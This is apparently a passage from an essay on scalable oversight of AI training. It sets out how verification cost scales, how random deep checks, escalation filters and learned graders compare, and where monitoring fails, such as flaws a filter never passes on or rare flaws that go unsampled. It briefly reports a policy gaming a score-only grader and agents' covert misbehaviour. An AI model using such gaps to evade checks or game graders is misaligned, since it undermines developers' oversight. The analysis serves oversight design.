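| Comparing one passage with a source | Little or none |
| Reading a whole piece of work | Cost grows roughly in step with its length |
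| Specialist knowledge | Cost jumps when the flaw needs a rarer specialist |
| Waiting for events | Cost grows if the policy takes on longer projects |

The Jacobian counterexample is strong evidence for the top row. The third row follows because longer work takes longer to read, though a good critic could reduce the reading by quoting the relevant passages. The bottom two rows depend largely on Catalini and colleagues' assumptions.

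Specialist knowledge is the most worrying of these, because the need for it can make verification impossible. Suppose a medical statistician could confirm in 15 minutes that the heart-drug report used an unsuitable test. A more capable policy then rewrites the report with a statistical method that only a dozen people understand. The evaluator now has to persuade one of them to help, and if the policy invents a new method, there may be nobody to ask. A simulation from the critic could make the flaw easy to confirm again, but only if it is a flaw that a simulation can expose.

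*The Verification Horizon* argues that checking a program has become harder than writing one. The argument is more convincing for whole programs than for single flaws, so it fits the lower half of the table better than the upper half.

Tracking the average time needed to confirm a flaw could mislead a developer, because training mainly removes the flaws that are quick to confirm. Suppose a model's outputs contain 80 flaws that take five minutes each to confirm and 20 that take ten hours each. The average is about two hours. If training removes 90 per cent of the quick ones, the average rises to more than seven hours, although no flaw has become harder to confirm and the total confirmation time has fallen slightly.

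### A measurement that would decide it

Researchers could answer the question by measuring how many hours experts need to confirm flaws in the work of successive models. They would give an old model and a new one the same kinds of task, at the greatest length each can handle, and collect flaws of the same type and seriousness from both. They would then time how long equally qualified specialists take to check a mixture of true and false critiques, using the method described earlier for grading flaws, and estimate *k* from the change in hours between models. The specialists shouldn't know which model produced the work.

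Researchers shouldn't match the flaws by apparent difficulty, because that would remove the effect they want to measure. Planting the same flaw, such as counting patients twice, in both models' programs would help separate two causes. If the planted flaw takes longer to confirm in the newer model's program, the surrounding code must be harder to check. If only the newer model's own flaws take longer, they are probably subtler than the older model's.

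A small experiment could rule out the more alarming possibilities. If confirmation times vary as widely as in the earlier log-normal example, the old model's median is one hour, and specialists stop after ten hours, about 20 flaws from each model would probably be enough to detect a tenfold rise in the median. Confirming them would take just under 200 hours. At $165 an hour, that is a little over $30,000, excluding the cost of the false critiques.

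Detecting a mere doubling of verification effort would take about 175 flaws from each model and roughly 1,200 hours, or $200,000. If the newer model's tasks were ten times as long, a doubling would correspond to a *k* of about 0.3, so verification effort would still grow much more slowly than the capability gap.

The researchers would have to repeat the experiment in several fields, since *k* could be very different for software and medicine. They should also report the share of flaws that nobody confirmed, because the median could stay the same for a newer model even if a tenth of its flaws were too hard for any specialist in the study to confirm.

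## How should a limited verification budget be spent?

A developer training a policy should usually spend most of its expert time on deep checks of a random sample of outputs if some serious flaws take much longer to confirm than others. If nearly all flaws are quick to confirm, a shallow check of every output is better. If one missed flaw could do great harm, the developer should use escalation, which means using a quick check of every output to choose which ones go to experts.

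### Three ways to spend 10,000 hours

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 medical reports, a critic makes one claim about each, and the developer can pay for 10,000 hours of expert time. In 200 reports the claim is true and an expert can confirm it in an hour. In another 200 it is true but takes 20 hours to confirm. The other 9,600 claims are false.

Under escalation, an AI filter that costs almost nothing to run reads every report and passes the 500 most suspicious to experts. Assume these include 180 of the quick flaws and 80 of the slow ones.

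| Method | Quick flaws confirmed | Slow flaws confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on every report | 200 | 0 |
| 20 hours on each of 500 random reports | 10 | 10 |
| 20 hours on each of the 500 reports the filter picks | 180 | 80 |

The random sample would be a poor way to correct these particular reports, but it can work for training, which depends on how much reward the policy can expect to lose for each kind of flaw. The policy loses reward for a slow flaw 5 per cent of the time under random sampling, compared with never under the shallow check, and the developer can make up for the other 95 per cent by raising the penalty.

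### Raising the penalty

Let *L* be the penalty the policy would receive for a flaw if experts checked every output. Suppose they check each output with probability *p* and the developer multiplies the penalty for a confirmed flaw by 1/*p*. The penalty *X* is then *L*/*p* with probability *p*, and otherwise zero, so

$$E[X] = p \cdot \frac{L}{p} = L$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = p\left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 - L^2 = \frac{L^2(1-p)}{p}$$

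The penalty is the same on average as if experts had checked everything, but it varies much more. When *p* is 1 per cent, its standard deviation is about ten times *L*.

In return, the experts can confirm flaws that take far longer to check. Spending one hour on every output takes the same total time as spending 100 hours on 1 per cent of them. In the earlier log-normal example, increasing the limit from one hour to 100 raised the share of flaws that evaluators could confirm from 50 to 98 per cent. Few of those checks used the full 100 hours, so if the critic's claims were all true, the same total time would be enough for deep checks of about 8 per cent of outputs. The standard deviation would then be only 3.3 times *L*.

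The same trade-off exists in law enforcement. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a higher fine can make up for a lower chance of catching offenders, which is also why a tax office can audit only a small share of returns. The argument fails when offenders can't pay the higher fine. A model in training doesn't have this limit, but many training methods clip or rescale large rewards, which would cancel some of the increase in the penalty.

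Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, applied a version of the idea to AI in his early essays. He proposed that people evaluate a random subset of a system's decisions, chosen after the system has acted. Because the system cannot predict which decisions will be checked, it cannot limit its good behavior to those. He also suggested sampling high-stakes decisions more often and scaling down the rewards for those decisions to match.

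In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions, relying on a reward model for the rest (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*).

### Where sampling fails

Checking a small random sample of outputs will probably miss any particular flawed one. During training that may not matter, because a report containing a dangerous drug interaction hurts nobody if nobody acts on it. But if a hospital uses the report and only 1 per cent of reports are checked, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody checks this one, and a large penalty afterwards wouldn't undo any harm to the patient.

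Noise also slows learning, particularly for rare flaws. With a 1 per cent sample, the policy has to produce about 9,900 outputs with the flaw, of which experts check 99, before the standard deviation of the average penalty falls to a tenth of *L*. If the flaw occurs in one output in 10,000, a training run of 100,000 outputs contains about ten examples, and there is a 90 per cent chance that experts check none of them.

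Deep checks are also slow. A check that takes one person 100 hours lasts two and a half working weeks, and the policy may have changed substantially by then. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, therefore distinguishes oversight that produces too few judgments from oversight that produces them too late.

Sampling doesn't help with flaws that no expert can confirm on any budget, because a penalty of zero multiplied by 100 is still zero. Shlegeris expects this to be less of a problem with early transformative models. He finds it implausible that people couldn't assess a dangerous action if they spent the AI project's whole budget on it, but very plausible that they couldn't within a realistic budget per action. Sampling is most useful for flaws that are expensive but possible to confirm.

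### Teaching a cheap grader

A developer can reduce the noise by using the sampled checks to train a cheap grader, which then scores every output. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this with two small models, one that wrote short stories and one that planned AI alignment experiments. Stronger models stood in for the experts. The researchers first measured how much each small model improved when an expert graded every output, which took on the order of 100,000 grades, and then how much of that improvement they could get with fewer expert grades.

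A weak model grading by itself achieved 8 per cent of the improvement for stories and 39 per cent for research plans. The researchers then periodically collected expert feedback on the policy's latest outputs and trained the grader to imitate it. For research plans, this achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert grades. For stories, a twentieth as many grades were enough for about 80 per cent of the improvement, and a third as many were enough for all of it.

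The experts' written reasons were important, because when the grader learned only from their numerical scores, the policy soon learned to get higher scores from the grader with stories that were worse by the experts' standards. Picking the outputs that the grader was least certain about was no better than picking at random in the version of the method the researchers tested.

These results are promising for sampling, but they come from stories, which an expert model can grade in one reading. They don't show that a cheap grader can learn to recognise a flaw that takes a specialist 100 hours to confirm. If it can't, it won't mark down any unchecked output for that flaw. Multiplying the penalty when a check finds the flaw would at least keep the policy's expected loss correct.

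How good the sampled checks should be depends on the total budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained models to answer two-option language questions. They assumed that correct labels cost $1 each and that labels from a weaker, less reliable model cost 10 cents. Buying only the cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with $256 or $512, and buying only the correct labels worked best with $1,024 or more. Larger models needed fewer labels, which fits Shlegeris's suggestion that developers may eventually do best with far fewer and much more expensive judgments.

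### Flaws that never reach the expert

Escalation has a ceiling of its own. If the filter misses a share *m* of the flaws, and experts confirm a share *v* of those that reach them, the whole process confirms

$$(1-m)\,v$$

In the example, the filter misses 20 quick flaws and 120 slow ones, so *m* is 35 per cent. The experts confirm every flaw they receive, but the process confirms only 65 per cent of all the flaws. Giving the experts twice as long would not raise that figure, because they never receive the other 140 reports.

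Training makes this worse. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of the flaws that the filter would catch and none of the others. Of the 166 flaws that remain, the filter misses 140, so its miss rate rises from 35 to 84 per cent.

The filter also wastes expert time on false alarms. In the example, 240 of the 500 reports it passes on are sound. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a filter which flags only 1 per cent of harmless actions still raises 10,000 false alarms for every million of them. But she also cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which, at that false-alarm rate, targeted escalation detected about 15 per cent more covert misbehaviour by AI agents than blanket oversight did.

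Jarmak recommends also reviewing a sample of the cases the filter did not flag, to estimate what it misses. A useful estimate can take a lot of work. If experts in the example spent a tenth of their time on 50 unflagged reports, they would have a 48 per cent chance of finding none of the 140 flaws the filter missed.

Sampling unflagged reports also corrects the training signal. The 1/*p* rule works even if the probability of being checked differs between outputs, as long as it is never zero. Without sampling, that probability is zero for every report the filter does not flag, and no multiplier can correct for that.

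A developer that wants the least noisy signal for training the policy should make the probability of checking a report proportional to the square root of the chance that it is flawed, assuming that flaws are equally serious and take equal effort to check. A flagged report is about 35 times as likely to be flawed as an unflagged one, so experts should check it about six times as often. Of 500 deep checks, roughly 120 would go to flagged reports and 380 to the rest. These checks would confirm only about 68 flaws, compared with 260 under pure escalation, so a developer that wants to repair as many reports as possible should use pure escalation instead.

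### Routing work between people and AI

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tested a form of escalation called hybridisation, in which an AI rater handles the items it is confident about and people rate the rest. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the most common one.

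The AI rater was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and a majority vote among people was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were right on 71.3 per cent and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Sending people only those sentences, and using the AI's ratings for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it was among the best on the same data, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

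The published figures also show that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences. It was confident about roughly 125 of those, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. Even if people had perfectly rated all 280 sentences they were given, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5 per cent.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that people might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive answer.

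The combined system reached 91.3 per cent when raters had search results and quotations and a majority vote decided each difficult sentence. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the raters had gained experience since the unassisted test. In a later round, people working alone scored 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer should therefore keep testing whether people still need the help they are given, and whether the AI is still passing them the right items.

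### Producing answers or checking them

Developers also have to divide computing power between producing answers and checking them. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods. In the first, a model answered a question many times and the most common answer was selected. In the second, the model produced fewer answers, wrote several checks of each, and chose the answer with the best average score.

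In the main test, on competition mathematics, the method with checks needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 per cent. Checks were most useful on hard problems. As the budget grew, it was best to increase both the number of answers and the number of checks per answer, but to increase answers faster. By the paper's fitted formulas, a budget with ten times as much computing should be spent on about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

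Checks that need less computing can make better use of a limited budget. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a small model that scores an answer without writing out its reasoning. The scores were poor by themselves, but combining them with voting gave up to 15.3 per cent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than more compute-intensive written checks did with the same total computing. In a summary of the work, Montgomery and colleagues point out a similar choice in training, where a more reliable verifier leaves less computing for attempts by the model being trained.

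Filtering out weak candidates before an expensive check can also help. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), checking everything took 64 verifier calls per problem and gave 45.0 per cent accuracy on mathematics problems. A system that first discarded weak candidates and then chose which of the rest to check reached 55.2 per cent with 44.8 calls. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that, on mathematics, letting a model reason for longer at the start used computing more efficiently than checking its answers afterwards.

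No fixed division of the budget works everywhere. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested fixed rules on mathematics, science questions and coding, and each rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Planning the division from a small set of labelled examples came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice.

Voting works only when answers can match, so it can't be used for reports on a heart drug, since no two will be the same. It is still useful to run a small pilot before committing the budget for checking reports. Computing also costs little compared with expert time. A 20-hour check at $150 an hour costs $3,000, so a developer can afford to have a model revise a report many times before a person reads it.

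### Evidence that is quick to inspect

If better evidence cut a deep check from 20 hours to five, experts in the example could check 2,000 reports instead of 500 on the same budget. The standard deviation of the penalty would fall from 4.4 times *L* to twice *L*.

Jarmak gives the example of an AI agent that changes how a program retries a failed request. The reviewer might read in a written explanation that the new version avoids overloading the server. A better interface would show the maximum number of attempts, the errors that trigger a retry, and a test that runs the program through a failure and recovery on a simulated clock. The reviewer could then see whether the retries stop.

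People are also more likely to check when checking is easy. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when verification took less effort or mistakes mattered more to them. Explanations helped only if they changed how people weighed that effort against the stakes. The experiments didn't cover long reports or the work of autonomous agents, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

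A convenient summary can hide the flaw, though. If the interface shows only the tests that passed, a reviewer may approve a change that is risky in a way the tests never covered. Reviewers need access to everything the interface leaves out, and some of the sampled deep checks should start from the full record.

### Choosing among the three

The developer should start with a pilot in which experts spend as long as they need on a small random sample of outputs and record how long each flaw takes to confirm. If nearly every serious flaw took about as long to confirm as the developer can spend on each output, it should check every output.

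If verification times vary by factors of ten or more and a single missed flaw does little harm, as is usual in training, the developer should check a random sample thoroughly. The sample should be large enough for experts to see about 100 examples of each kind of flaw that matters. If the budget is too small for that, the developer should check suspicious or high-stakes outputs more often and adjust the penalties to match the checking rates.

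If one missed flaw could do great harm, the developer should use escalation and hold back every flagged output until an expert has checked it. Whether the unflagged outputs are safe to release depends on the filter's miss rate. An expert should check an unflagged output too whenever

$$\text{chance that it is flawed} \times \text{harm if it is} > \text{cost of the check}$$

In the example, an unflagged report has a 1.5 per cent chance of being flawed and a deep check costs $3,000. Assuming the check would confirm the flaw, it is worth paying for if a flaw would do more than about $200,000 of harm. A missed drug interaction that kills a patient does far more harm than that. When such a flaw is possible, an expert should check every report before a doctor relies on it, and if the developer can't afford that, it shouldn't release the reports.
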